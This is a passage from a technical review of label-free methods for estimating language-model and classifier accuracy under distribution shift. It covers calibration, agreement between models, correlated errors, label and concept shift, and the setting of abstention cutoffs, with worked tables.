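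*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) uses exact matching to decide whether two answers agree in mathematics, and mutual entailment for other questions. Its rule for correctness on the other questions is looser, accepting any answer that contains the reference answer or is contained in it. If the reference answer is "1969", both answers above are right but don't agree. This can't happen in classification, where two right answers always match. With written answers, some disagreement is only a difference in wording or detail, which makes an estimate based on disagreement too pessimistic. Zollo and colleagues saw no significant difference when they replaced entailment with string comparison, so the choice may matter little for short answers.

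When answers are scored by word overlap, an average F1 of 80% doesn't mean that 80% of them are right, because many partly right answers could produce the same average. An error limit has no clear meaning until the user decides how little overlap makes an answer wrong.

### Which confidence score?

A language model generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a probability. Averaging those probabilities over a response gives a confidence score with almost no extra computation. A user can also ask the model how likely its answer is to be right, or ask the same question many times and count how often the answers match.

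Zollo and colleagues compared these scores on nine openly available reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The models had up to 14 billion parameters and answered questions from two mathematics sets and three factual sets. For stated confidence, the researchers tried ten prompts and kept the best one.

| Score | Calibration error, mathematics | Calibration error, factual questions | Ranking |
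|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, whole response | 10.2 | 29.3 | 0.66 |
| Token probability, final answer only | 14.7 | 44.5 | 0.62 |
| Stated confidence | 13.5 | 40.1 | 0.64 |
| Agreement among 100 sampled answers | 3.7 | 14.4 | 0.84 |

Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between confidence and accuracy. The last column gives the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, averaged over all tasks; 0.5 is no better than guessing. Sampled agreement is clearly the best on every measure, but it requires 100 extra responses to each question.

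Token probability and stated confidence became less well calibrated as accuracy fell. The largest Qwen model answered 95% of questions correctly in GSM8K (school mathematics) but only 46% in WebQuestions (factual questions that people typed into a search engine). A user moving to a harder domain can therefore expect these scores to overstate accuracy most where the model is weakest.

### What is the source domain?

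For setting an abstention threshold, the source domain is whatever set of labeled questions the user has, which need not resemble the model's training data. Legal questions, for example, could be missing from the labeled set but well covered in the training data, or the reverse.

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, instead defined the source as the prompts used for instruction tuning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. They split WildChat, a collection of a million real requests to OpenAI models, by date, type of user and location, and trained 81 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on parts of it. A GPT-4o judge compared each model's answers on a new slice with those of a model trained on data from that slice. The model trained on a different slice lost 73% of the comparisons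 on average, and 88% when the two slices came from different types of user.

A loss only means that the judge preferred the other answer, so these figures don't measure how many answers were wrong. But they suggest that a domain shift can happen in ordinary use, without any change of subject that the model's owner would notice.

### Agreement-on-the-line after fine-tuning

The reading-comprehension result from Baek and colleagues came from questions about Amazon reviews, with F1 as the measure of both accuracy and agreement.

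Saxena and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test on foundation models in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*. A developer trains such a model once on general data, then fine-tunes it by training it a little further on a particular task.

Light fine-tuning causes a problem for the method, which needs models that agree much less on the target than on the source. Fine-tuned copies of one network stay close to their shared starting point, so they may make the same mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. If accuracy falls from 80% to 65% but agreement between models falls only from 85% to 83%, the method will estimate almost no drop in accuracy from the agreement line.

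Saxena and colleagues made the copies differ by shuffling the training examples, giving each copy a different 10% of the data, or starting each copy with a random head (the final layer, which turns the network's internal representation into an answer). The table gives ALine-D's error as a percentage of the true score, so an estimate of 55% for a true accuracy of 50% has an error of 10%.

| What differs between copies | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Amazon questions | Reddit questions | Sentence pairs (SNLI) |
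|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random head | 14.6 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 11.7 |
| Order of examples | 37.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 15.4 |
| Choice of examples | 35.9 | 16.2 | 13.9 | 15.5 |

Saxena and colleagues propose random heads as the remedy, but these don't always work best. On SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, different subsets of the data did slightly better than random heads when they trained only the head of a GPT-2 model. When models wrote their answers instead of marking a span of the passage, all three kinds of variation produced a usable line. With random starting weights, the estimates missed F1 by 1.3 to 3.5 points, or 5% to 14% of the true score. This implies that the models scored only 25 to 30 out of 100, so the evidence is about very weak models.

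The collection can also consist of different foundation models. Saxena and colleagues fine-tuned eleven language models, from small OPT and GPT-2 models to 7-billion-parameter models based on Llama 2, and both accuracy and agreement lay on a single line. Image models pretrained on different data, by contrast, can lie on different lines. Saxena and colleagues suspect that the language models shared a line because they had learned from similar text.

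With this mixed collection, errors on the question-answering shifts were small:

| Target questions | ALine-D | Difference of confidences | ATC | Plain agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 3.6 | 9.2 | 19.1 | 26.6 |
| Amazon reviews | 3.6 | 7.3 | 24.4 | 26.5 |
| New York Times articles | 1.6 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 23.5 |
| New Wikipedia articles | 6.3 | 7.5 | 5.2 | 25.2 |

For a model with a true score of 70%, a relative error of 3.6% is about 2.5 points. Saxena and colleagues report a lead of up to 20% over the next best confidence method, but that is the gap to ATC on Amazon reviews. Difference of confidences did better than ATC there, and the gap to it was about 4%. Neither method has an obvious version for F1, so they used both to estimate the share of exact matches instead.

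ALine-D can fail even when agreement fits a line closely. On CIFAR-100 images corrupted with glass blur, R² for agreement was 0.93 and ALine-D was off by 66%. The comparison left out every shift where this R² was 0.95 or lower, and ATC was usually more accurate on those shifts.

The method failed without fine-tuning, which is a more serious limit for most users because people usually use commercial language models without fine-tuning them. When Saxena and colleagues tested saved copies of OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, without fine-tuning, they found only a weak linear relation. They estimate accuracy over a whole domain, set no cutoff, and leave long answers for future work.

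### Learning from other models' results

Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Evaluate*, estimate the accuracy of a new model without retraining it. Their method, MetaEvaluator, learns how distance from the training data translates into accuracy across a pool of reference models. They tested it on image classification and on text-to-SQL, where a model turns a plain-language question into a database query:

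1. Generate a large set of examples with known answers. Pham and colleagues made 3.4 million database questions and 2.5 million images for an estimated cost of under $1,000.
2. Draw many subsets. For each reference model, compute three measures of how far each subset lies from the model's own training data, and record its true accuracy on the subset.
3. Train a small network to predict accuracy from those distances and a short list of numbers that describes the model.
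4. For a new model, adjust only the short list, using labeled subsets. Then measure the distance to the unlabeled target data and read off the prediction.

On text-to-SQL, the mean absolute error was 3.7 points, compared with 15.9 for difference of confidences and 17.7 for ATC. On images, it was 3.8 points, compared with 16.6 and 17.5. The error was 4.7 points for five models that the researchers treated as available only through their text output, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5.

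These results are promising, but ATC did far worse here than in Garg and colleagues' tests, where its errors on natural image shifts were mostly below five points. The method also needs labeled examples of the same kind of task, though none from the target. It measures distance from the model's training data, which outsiders don't have for a commercial model, so they would have to find a stand-in.

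MetaEvaluator estimates one accuracy figure per dataset and doesn't set a cutoff. In principle, a user could apply it to only the answers above a candidate cutoff, but its training subsets vary in subject and style, and the published tests don't cover subsets chosen for high confidence.

### Calibrating with pairs of answers

Zollo and colleagues work on individual answers, which is closer to what a cutoff requires. Their method, binary agreement for self-consistency calibration (BASC), gets much of the benefit of sampled agreement without asking every question 100 times. Self-consistency is the chance that a fresh attempt at a question gives the same answer. BASC learns to predict it from unlabeled questions:

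1. Ask the model each question twice, and record whether the second answer matches the first.
2. On half of the questions, train a small model to predict a match from the language model's internal state at the end of its first response. The prediction becomes the new confidence score. A simpler version skips this step and uses token probability.
3. On the other half, sort the answers by score and fit a staircase that gives the match rate at each score. The staircase can't go down, so wherever the match rate falls as the score rises, the fit merges neighboring answers and gives them their average.
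4. In use, generate one response, compute its score, and read its confidence off the staircase.

Suppose six answers have scores of 0.55, 0.62, 0.70, 0.78, 0.85 and 0.93, and all but those scored 0.55 and 0.70 get a matching second answer. The fit merges the answers scored 0.62 and 0.70, so the steps are 0%, 50% and 100%. A new answer with a score of 0.68 is closest to 0.70, so it gets 50%.

Two answers to one question are weak evidence about that question, but two per question are enough to estimate average self-consistency over many questions with similar scores. For example, if the second answer matches the first on 120 of 200 such questions, their average self-consistency is about 60%.

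The researchers used 400 unlabeled questions per dataset, then repeated the test with unlabeled questions from a different domain. For the language tests, they switched between groups of languages in a multilingual mathematics set covering eight languages, such as from Romance languages to the rest. For the other tests, they switched between the two mathematics sets and among the three factual sets. The table shows calibration error in points.

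| Confidence | Same domain, mathematics | Same domain, factual | New languages | New mathematics set | New factual set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probability | 10.2 | 29.3 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 29.0 |
| BASC with token probability | 4.5 | 9.4 | 8.1 | 14.0 | 18.0 |
| BASC with a learned score | 4.6 | 11.9 | 7.6 | 9.5 | 15.7 |
| 100 sampled answers | 3.7 | 14.4 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 14.1 |

Within one domain, BASC's error was less than half that of token probability. When the domain changed, it still helped with languages and factual questions, but on a new mathematics set the learned score was barely better than raw token probability, and the simpler version was worse.

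Zollo and colleagues prove that BASC's confidence becomes calibrated to self-consistency as the number of unlabeled questions grows, however poor the original score is. Among answers given 80% confidence, for example, a fresh attempt would give the same answer about 80% of the time. A single answer's self-consistency can still be far from 80%, especially if the original score is poor. Halving the bound on the calibration error takes roughly 64 times as many questions. The proof assumes that the unlabeled questions and the later ones come from the same distribution, so it doesn't apply if the distribution shifts. The method needs no labels, so a user can avoid this problem by collecting the pairs on the target domain.

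Even then, the guarantee covers only self-consistency. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in 95 of 100 attempts, BASC could correctly predict a 95% chance of a match and so assign 95% confidence to a wrong answer.

BASC doesn't set a cutoff for an error limit either. Zollo and colleagues withheld a fixed share of the answers, from 5% to 90%, and found that average confidence stayed fairly close to accuracy among the rest. A user could derive a cutoff by taking the calibrated confidence at face value. Suppose 1,000 target answers fall on four steps:

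| Confidence | Answers | Expected wrong | Accepted error if the cutoff is here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 20 | 5.0% |
| 85% | 200 | 30 | 8.3% |
| 60% | 250 | 100 | 17.6% |
| 30% | 150 | 105 | 25.5% |

With a 10% error limit, the cutoff is 85% and coverage is 60%. If the top two confidence levels are each five points too high, the error rate among accepted answers is 13.3%. A five-point overestimate is realistic, since the average calibration error on factual questions was 9 to 12 points even without a domain shift.

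### When different models make the same mistake

Asking a different model can catch an error that one model keeps repeating. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compares this with asking the same model again, using questions that ask for a rough numerical estimate. On the main dataset, the correlation between errors was 0.91 for two attempts by the same model and 0.59 for two different models. A second model is therefore a better check than a second attempt, but its errors are still far from independent of the first model's.

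Language models also tend to make the same mistakes on multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-choice exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong choices. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-choice questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing. Errors were more similar between models from the same company or with the same design, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

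Models' errors can overlap even more in a specialized domain. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

The earlier formula for disagreement covered questions with two possible answers. With more answers to choose from, it becomes

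disagreement = first model's error + second model's error − (share both get wrong) × (1 + s)

where s is the share of joint mistakes on which they give the same wrong answer. Suppose each model is wrong on 20% of the questions. The table gives the disagreement rate, which would be 20% if it matched the error rate.

| Share of the first model's mistakes that the second also gets wrong | s = 33% | s = 60% | s = 87% |
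|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent) | 34.7% | 33.6% | 32.5% |
| 50% | 26.7% | 24.0% | 21.3% |
| 70% | 21.3% | 17.6% | 13.8% |
| 80% | 18.7% | 14.4% | 10.1% |

The more often the models choose the same wrong answer, the less their mistakes have to overlap for disagreement to understate the error. At s = 60%, the method overestimates accuracy once the second model shares more than 62.5% of the first model's mistakes.

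*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) provides a real measure of overlap. Three leading models from different companies, acting as judges of other models' responses, were 91% to 93% accurate, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If each judgment is a choice between two responses and each judge is 92% accurate, the results for a pair of judges are:

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.56 |
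|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 0.6% | 4.8% |
| Disagreement | 14.7% | 6.5% |
| Error among the judgments on which they agree | 0.8% | 5.1% |

The 6.5% estimate of overall error is only a little below the true 8%. But if a system accepted a judgment whenever the two judges agreed, 5.1% of the accepted judgments would be wrong. That is almost seven times the rate expected if the judges' errors were independent, and it exceeds a 5% error limit.

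Using a stronger model's answers as labels has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues found that such a judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their answers as right when it had made the same mistakes. If a model is wrong on 20% of questions, its judge on 10%, and both on 8%, and s is 60%, the formula above gives an estimated accuracy of 82.8%, when the true accuracy is 80%.

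Choosing a second model that is less similar to the first can reduce the overlap in their mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models on ten benchmarks. They measured how similar two models are by compressing their answers to the same open-ended prompts together, since texts that share patterns compress into less space, and corrected for how often each character appears. On a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, the overlap in mistakes averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. When pairs were compared by how similar their answers were in meaning, the overlap barely differed (0.141 and 0.139).

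The compression test needs no labels, so a user could run it before choosing a second model. But the relationship is modest, with a rank correlation of about −0.2 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Even the least similar pairs shared more mistakes than expected by chance.

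## Which shifts make the estimates fail without warning?

An estimate fails silently when it puts accepted error within the limit, the true accepted error is over the limit, and nothing computed without labels shows the gap. Shared mistakes between language models are one cause, but every estimator has some kind of shift that misleads it, and some of those shifts are easier to notice than others.

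### Why a cutoff is hit harder than total accuracy

Once there is a cutoff, the model withholds its low-confidence answers, so the errors that remain are confident ones. These are the errors that label-free estimators are most likely to miss.

As the three-band example for choosing a cutoff showed, extra confident errors raise accepted error by more than total error, and the gap widens as coverage falls. Suppose the error limit is 5% and the estimate of accepted error is 4%, which would be correct without the extra errors. This is how many it takes to use up the margin:

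| Coverage | Extra confident errors per 1,000 inputs | Rise in total error |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 0.8 points |
| 40% | 4 | 0.4 points |
| 10% | 1 | 0.1 points |

The smallest average error that Garg and colleagues reported for ATC's accuracy estimates was 0.8 percentage points, on new ImageNet photographs, or eight answers in 1,000. If those eight were confident errors that the estimate missed, any cutoff with less than 80% coverage would break the limit in this example.

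A stricter cutoff can raise the error rate on accepted inputs. If four extra errors per 1,000 inputs all have top scores, they add one percentage point to that rate at 40% coverage and four points at 10% coverage.

### Kinds of input that the source lacks

The target domain may contain a kind of input that the source domain doesn't, such as a breed of dog missing from the training photographs. This is formally covariate shift, because the right label for each input hasn't changed. But the source has no labeled examples of the new breed, so source labels can't be used to measure the model's accuracy on it.

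Garg and colleagues tested this with BREEDS, four datasets that group ImageNet's categories into broader ones, such as "dog". They trained the network on some members of each group, then tested the estimators on new and corrupted photographs of those members and on photographs of members the network had never seen. Each cell gives the MAE after temperature scaling, first for the seen members and then for the unseen ones.

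| Dataset | Average confidence | Importance weighting by score | Disagreement between two runs | ATC, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 10.88 → 21.64 | 11.14 → 22.02 | 10.71 → 20.61 | 4.19 → 6.63 |
| Entity-30 | 14.30 → 26.27 | 14.46 → 26.85 | 12.92 → 23.16 | 7.64 → 10.57 |
| Living-17 | 10.46 → 26.11 | 11.05 → 26.96 | 9.87 → 23.53 | 4.21 → 11.39 |
| Nonliving-26 | 16.14 → 29.87 | 17.17 → 31.53 | 16.63 → 29.56 | 10.26 → 18.26 |

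ATC was the best of these methods everywhere, but an error of 11 or 18 points is too large for setting a cutoff. On new members, ATC worked better with entropy than with the other score in all four datasets, while the two scores worked about equally well on familiar members. Nobody could have known from the source data that entropy would be better on new members.

The estimates were almost certainly too high, although an MAE doesn't show the direction of the error. Temperature scaling normally lowers the scores of an overconfident network, and on the new members of Entity-13 it cut the error of average confidence from 38.3 to 21.6 points. If the estimates had been too low, lowering the scores would have increased the error.

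The network must therefore have been confident about many photographs that it got wrong. The large errors in the estimates based on disagreement suggest that two copies of the network often made the same mistakes on these photographs, since copies that made different mistakes would have disagreed much more.

Garg and colleagues didn't measure accepted error, and these figures limit it only loosely. Suppose a model answers 60% of the inputs and the estimate of total accuracy is 11.4 points too high. If the model abstains on all the errors that the estimate missed, accepted error is as predicted. If it answers all of them, accepted error is 19 points higher than predicted.

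### Changed label frequencies

In medicine, the share of patients with a disease often differs between hospitals. If the disease looks the same everywhere, this is label shift. Flühmann and colleagues studied its effect on chest X-rays, where total accuracy is a poor guide because most patients may be healthy. They wanted to estimate the whole confusion matrix, which counts the right and wrong "yes" and "no" answers separately.

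Their extension of ATC works in four steps:

1. Split the labeled source images into those the classifier answered "yes" and those it answered "no".
2. For each group, find the score level at which the share of answers above it equals the share that are right.
3. On the target, take the share of "yes" answers above the "yes" level as the estimated share that are right, and do the same for "no".
4. Multiply these shares by the numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. This gives the four counts, from which any other measure follows, such as the share of sick patients that the classifier finds.

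Difference of confidences extends in the same way, with a separate correction for each group.

The researchers trained classifiers for three conditions on each of three public X-ray collections, then tested each classifier on its own collection and on the other two. The error in estimated accuracy averaged 0.7 points on the classifier's own collection and about 5 points on the others. The ATC version did best overall. Average confidence gave very poor estimates of how many "yes" answers were right, which they attribute to poor calibration.

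They then simulated label shift for one condition, fluid around the lungs, which 38% of the source images showed. They drew test sets of 1,000 images in which the share ranged from 5% to 95%, and repeated each draw 50 times. Every method did worse as the share moved away from 38%. The confusion-matrix versions gave the closest estimates for measures that depend on how common the condition is, such as accuracy, but their errors were still large.

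To see which way the error can go, suppose a classifier answers "yes" for 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, and the share of sick patients falls from 40% to 10%.

| Answers per 1,000 patients | Source, 40% sick | Target, 10% sick |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes", right | 320 | 80 |
| "Yes", wrong | 60 | 90 |
| "No", right | 540 | 810 |
| "No", wrong | 80 | 20 |

In the source data, 320 of the 380 "yes" answers are right, so ATC sets its "yes" level to leave 320 "yes" answers above it. Suppose 300 of these are right and 20 are wrong, and that 500 right and 40 wrong "no" answers lie above the "no" level. Under label shift, the proportions within each true class stay the same on the target.

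| | Source | Target, estimated | Target, true |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers that are right | 84.2% | 61.8% | 47.1% |
| "No" answers that are right | 87.1% | 91.6% | 97.6% |
| Total accuracy | 86.0% | 86.5% | 89.0% |

The estimate for "yes" answers is almost 15 points too high, although the estimate of total accuracy is slightly too low and so looks safe. If the hospital lets the classifier report a "yes" without a radiologist when the score is above the "yes" level, 20 of the 320 such reports on the source are wrong (6.3%), compared with 30 of 105 on the target (28.6%).

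If the disease becomes more common, the estimate becomes too high for the "no" answers instead. With 80% of patients sick, 52.9% of the "no" answers are right, but the estimate is 72.5%. The estimate of total accuracy is also too high, at 85.3% instead of 82%.

Estimators that compare the mix of predicted labels with the source mix can fail when the true mix changes. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) tests one called POT, which uses optimal transport and takes the mix of labels in the training data as its reference. As the detector's predictions drifted away from that mix, average confidence became less accurate, while most of POT's estimates were off by less than 10 points. The reference works well as long as the true mix stays the same. If the true mix changes and the detector correctly follows it, POT would tend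 to count the change as errors, as confidence optimal transport does in the kettle example.

### Answers that have gone out of date

Scores, coverage and agreement depend only on the inputs and the models, so if concept shift changes only the correct answers, every label-free estimator gives the same estimate as before.

Concept shift also does the most damage where the model is most accurate. Suppose that a share c of the right answers to yes-or-no questions flips at random, perhaps because a rule has changed. An answer that was right becomes wrong with probability c, and a wrong one becomes right with the same probability, so

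new error = old error + c × (1 − 2 × old error)

Here is the effect of c = 5% on the three-band example:

| Score band | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | 2% | 6.8% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 15% | 18.5% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 47.5% | 47.8% |
| All target answers | 24.1% | 26.7% |
| Answers accepted at the cutoff of 0.688 | 10.0% | 14.0% |

Total error rises by 2.6 points and accepted error by 4. The total rises less because answers in the bottom band were little better than guesses, so changing the right answers hardly affects their error rate. A stricter cutoff has limited value, because accepted error can't fall below c, the share of right answers that have flipped. If c is 12%, no cutoff can bring accepted error down to a 10% limit.

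With open-ended questions the formula gives a higher error, because an answer that was wrong before the change will rarely be right after it. The new error is then close to old error + c × (1 − old error).

Language models are especially vulnerable because their knowledge stops at a training date while facts keep changing. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) separates two kinds of wrong answer to questions about facts that have since changed. In "stale recall", the model gives an answer that was right during its training, such as naming Wolf as the governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, when Shapiro held the post. In "confabulation", it names someone who never held the post.

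Disagreement seems more likely to expose confabulated answers than stale ones, since invented names can vary from one attempt to the next. The training text supported the stale answer, perhaps many times, so repeated attempts may well give the same name, and another model trained on text from the same period may give it too. A newer model could disagree, but only because its training text contained the new answer, which in effect makes the model a source of target labels.

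Outdated answers can also do harm on questions that don't appear to be about dates. *LLMLagBench* (2025) describes a model that gave health advice based on outdated thresholds, which protected patients less than the current ones, with no warning that they might be out of date. The paper also found that several models have more than one partial cutoff date, which makes it hard to list the affected questions in advance. A model's stated cutoff may also be too early.

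Tests of confidence scores may not cover claims whose truth changes over time. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), for example, excludes such claims when it tests whether models' factual claims are right as often as their stated confidence implies. Good calibration in a test like this is therefore no evidence that a model is well calibrated on changing facts.

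### Cues that every model learned

Liang and colleagues found that when many models learn the same misleading cue, they agree with each other more often than they are right. How much this changes a cutoff is easiest to see with two models that tell cats from dogs.

Suppose the animal appears against its usual background in 90% of the source photographs and half of the target photographs. When the background is usual, each model is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When it is unusual, it leads both models to a wrong answer on 60% of the photographs. On the other 40%, each model is right 90% of the time, again independently.

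| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the models | 90.7% | 91.7% |
| Error estimated from disagreement | 9.3% | 8.3% |
| True error of each model | 10.9% | 34.5% |
| Error among answers on which they agree | 6.9% | 33.1% |

Disagreement between the models estimates the error well on the source, but on the target the models agree slightly more often while the error triples. A system that answers only when the models agree would have met a 10% error limit on the source. On the target, it would get a third of its answers wrong with almost no change in coverage.

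Confidence-based estimators do better here because confidence scores often fall when a cue conflicts with the real evidence. Flühmann and colleagues tested this by adding two white vertical bars to the sides of chest X-rays. In 80% of the training images, the bars were present if the patient had the condition and absent otherwise. They then varied the share of test images that followed this pattern from 0% to 100%.

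As exceptions became more common, the classifier got worse and the estimates fell, but not far enough. When exceptions were rarer than in training, the estimates were too low. The ATC methods gave the closest estimates, and the researchers think average confidence and difference of confidences did worse because of poor calibration on the exceptions.

This is the same kind of shift as in the cow and camel model, where ATC is exact for any mix of backgrounds. ATC was not exact for a network trained on real images, even with a cue that the researchers had designed. The proof that ATC is exact assumes that right and wrong answers on the unusual background are spread evenly over the scores, and nothing makes a deep network meet that condition.

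### When better source accuracy means worse target accuracy

Agreement-on-the-line assumes that models that do better on the source also do better on the target. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found cases where the reverse is true.

Their main test used Camelyon17, the tumor slides on which accuracy-on-the-line had already failed. They took ten networks that differed only in the random seed used for pretraining, then retrained just the final layer of each with ten new seeds and one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly every network, the classifiers with higher source accuracy tended to have lower target accuracy, although source accuracy varied little among them.

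To see a wider range of results, the researchers trained 24 final layers at a time with a penalty for relying on the same features. Target accuracy now rose with source accuracy up to a point and then clearly fell. They also ran ordinary training methods on five other datasets and found inverse patterns of varying strength on four. Two clear cases were datasets of research papers from different years and of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds.

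Teney and colleagues also explain why earlier studies missed this. When they plotted only the classifiers trained for ten passes and put all ten networks on one chart, the falling pattern disappeared. The points instead formed a vertical line, with similar source accuracies and very different target accuracies, as an earlier large study had reported. Keeping only the models with the best source accuracy hides the pattern too.

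Their theoretical example is a linear model that can use both reliable and misleading features. Adding another misleading feature always reduces the model's error on the source, but it also increases the error on the target if the link between that feature and the label changes enough there.

Sanyal and colleagues found that wrong labels in the training data can lead to the same result. A network trained until it reproduces every label has to memorize the wrong ones too. Because the useful features indicate the right label, the network can only memorize a wrong one by using features unrelated to the task. These features do little harm on the source domain, but a shift in them can change the network's answers.

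They fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was linked to the label, and gave half of the images a chance to have a wrong label:

| Training | Source and target accuracy |
|---|---|
| Wrong labels, all memorized | Move in opposite directions |
| No wrong labels | Rise together |
| Wrong labels, not fully memorized | Rise together, but less closely |

The misleading link between region and label did not by itself reverse the relation between source and target accuracy. In a test on colored digits, the relation also turned negative as the share of wrong labels grew. In the simulations, more training data raised source accuracy but lowered target accuracy.

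They also prove a bound for linear classifiers, which shows why many small dependencies can be dangerous. Take an input that the classifier gets right, and suppose the following:

- The classifier puts equal weight on k irrelevant features.
- The shift moves each of these features by 0.5 on average in the direction that hurts, with random variation of standard deviation 1.
- The input's margin, its distance from the point where the answer changes, is at most twice the weight on one feature.

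The chance that the shift makes the answer wrong is then at least

1 − exp(−k × (0.5 − 2 ÷ k)² ÷ 2)

That is 36% for 10 irrelevant features and 98% for 40. Inputs with large margins are safer, so a strict margin cutoff offers some protection in this setting.

These results are more about choosing among models than judging a single one. A developer who replaces a classifier with a version that scores higher on the source may get more confident errors on the target. Similarly, if the agreement line rises while the accuracy line falls, ALine-S will overestimate accuracy for the models that score highest on the source. Both studies measured accuracy, so it is unknown whether the agreement line would also fall.

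Teney and colleagues say they can't estimate how common the inverse pattern is, and their widest ranges came from final layers trained to differ from each other. The thousands of ordinary models that Miller and colleagues tested mostly followed a rising line. But you can't tell from the source data alone which pattern a new domain will follow.

### Which failures leave a trace

Only some of these shifts change the unlabeled data, and a change doesn't always show how large the error is.

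A model's out-of-date answers may be undetectable from its inputs and outputs. If people keep asking the same questions in the same proportions, the target inputs and outputs look just like the source ones, and even a perfect comparison would find no difference. The only remedy is information from outside the data, such as new labels, a newer model or knowledge that a rule has changed.

A change in label frequencies shows up in the mix of answers. In the X-ray example, the share of "yes" answers falls from 38% to 17%. If the user knows that this is label shift, the 17% is enough to correct the estimate. Solving 0.8 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.17 gives p = 10% for the share of sick patients. The share of "yes" answers that are right is then 0.8 × 10% ÷ 17% = 47.1%, which is the true figure.

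*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang and Batista, 2026) proposes a method that updates its estimate of the new mix of labels after each input. It beat the best earlier methods of its kind on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits. Like the simpler calculation, it assumes that the distribution of inputs within each label hasn't changed.

If the fall in "yes" answers came from covariate shift instead, 84.2% of them could still be right. The unlabeled data fit both explanations, as in the example with inputs A and B, so the user can tell that something has changed but not whether a "yes" is still reliable. Correcting for a visible change in the label mix also does not correct for a concept shift that happens at the same time.

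New kinds of input usually look different from anything in the source, even when the scores stay high, so comparing the inputs can reveal a shift that comparing the scores would miss. Comparing the inputs doesn't show how many of the new ones the model gets wrong, and many of them could be easy.

A shared cue is harder to notice. In the cat and dog example, indoor photographs could be just as common in both domains, with only the combinations of animal and background changing. Someone who recorded the animal and background in each photograph could see the change. Comparing the models' internal features may not reveal it, because models that rely mostly on the background may represent the animal too poorly. Agreement between the models moves by only one point, and in the wrong direction.

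ATC's failure on cows and camels whose shapes are harder to tell apart also shows in the scores, because the highest ones are missing from the target data. A single model's scores show no sign of an inverse relation between source and target accuracy, but the agreement rates among a collection of models may scatter instead of forming a line, as they did for a varied set of networks on Camelyon17.

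The table lists the direction of error for each shift. "Too high" means the estimate exceeds the true accuracy, which is the unsafe direction for a cutoff.

| Shift | Estimators affected | Direction of error | Trace in unlabeled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of input | All those tested, ATC least | Almost certainly too high | Inputs look new, but scores can stay high |
| A label becomes rarer | ATC with separate "yes" and "no" levels | Too high for answers that give that label, too low for the others | The label appears less often among the answers |
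| A label becomes more common | ATC with separate "yes" and "no" levels | Too low for answers that give that label, too high for the others | The label appears more often among the answers |
| The true label mix changes and the model follows it | Confidence optimal transport, POT | Too low | The mix of answers changes |
| The right answers change | All | Too high | None if the inputs stay the same |
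| Exceptions to a shared cue become more common | Disagreement, agreement-on-the-line | Too high | Agreement barely moves |
| Exceptions to a shared cue become more common | Average confidence, difference of confidences, ATC | Too high | Scores fall, but too little |
| The reliable features become weaker | ATC | Too high | The highest scores disappear |
| Source and target accuracy move in opposite directions | Agreement-on-the-line, if its line still rises | Too high for the models with the best source accuracy | None in one model, sometimes scattered agreement in a collection |

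## Which checks can catch a wrong estimate?

Some checks need only unlabeled data, while others need a few dozen target labels. Each label-free check assumes something about the shift and can miss a bad estimate when that assumption is false.

### Is the agreement line straight?

Agreement-on-the-line has a built-in check that needs no labels. The R² of the fitted agreement line measures how closely pairs of models follow it, but relying on R² assumes that accuracy follows the same line.

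In the tests by Baek and colleagues, the check would have caught the wrong estimates for the tumor slides and the wild animals. It would have missed the one for CIFAR-10.2, where the two lines were straight but didn't coincide.

Shared mistakes can leave the line almost perfectly straight. Suppose that every model gives the same wrong answer on 20% of the target inputs, and that the models behave on the rest exactly as they do on the source. Then

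target agreement = 20% + 0.8 × source agreement

target accuracy = 0.8 × source accuracy

Five pairs of models with source agreements of 70%, 75%, 80%, 85% and 90% would have target agreements of 76%, 80%, 84%, 88% and 92%. A line fitted to these rates on the probit scale has an R² above 0.999. For a model with 85% source accuracy, the line predicts 88% target accuracy, even though the true figure is 68%.

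If the models give the same wrong answers on 20% of the new domain, they might agree more there than on the old domain, which a careful user could find suspicious. But agreement can fall instead if the other 80% of inputs are also harder. If agreement on those inputs falls from 80% to 70%, total agreement falls from 80% to 76%, which looks like a mild shift. A model whose accuracy on them also falls from 80% to 70% would get only 56% of the new domain right.

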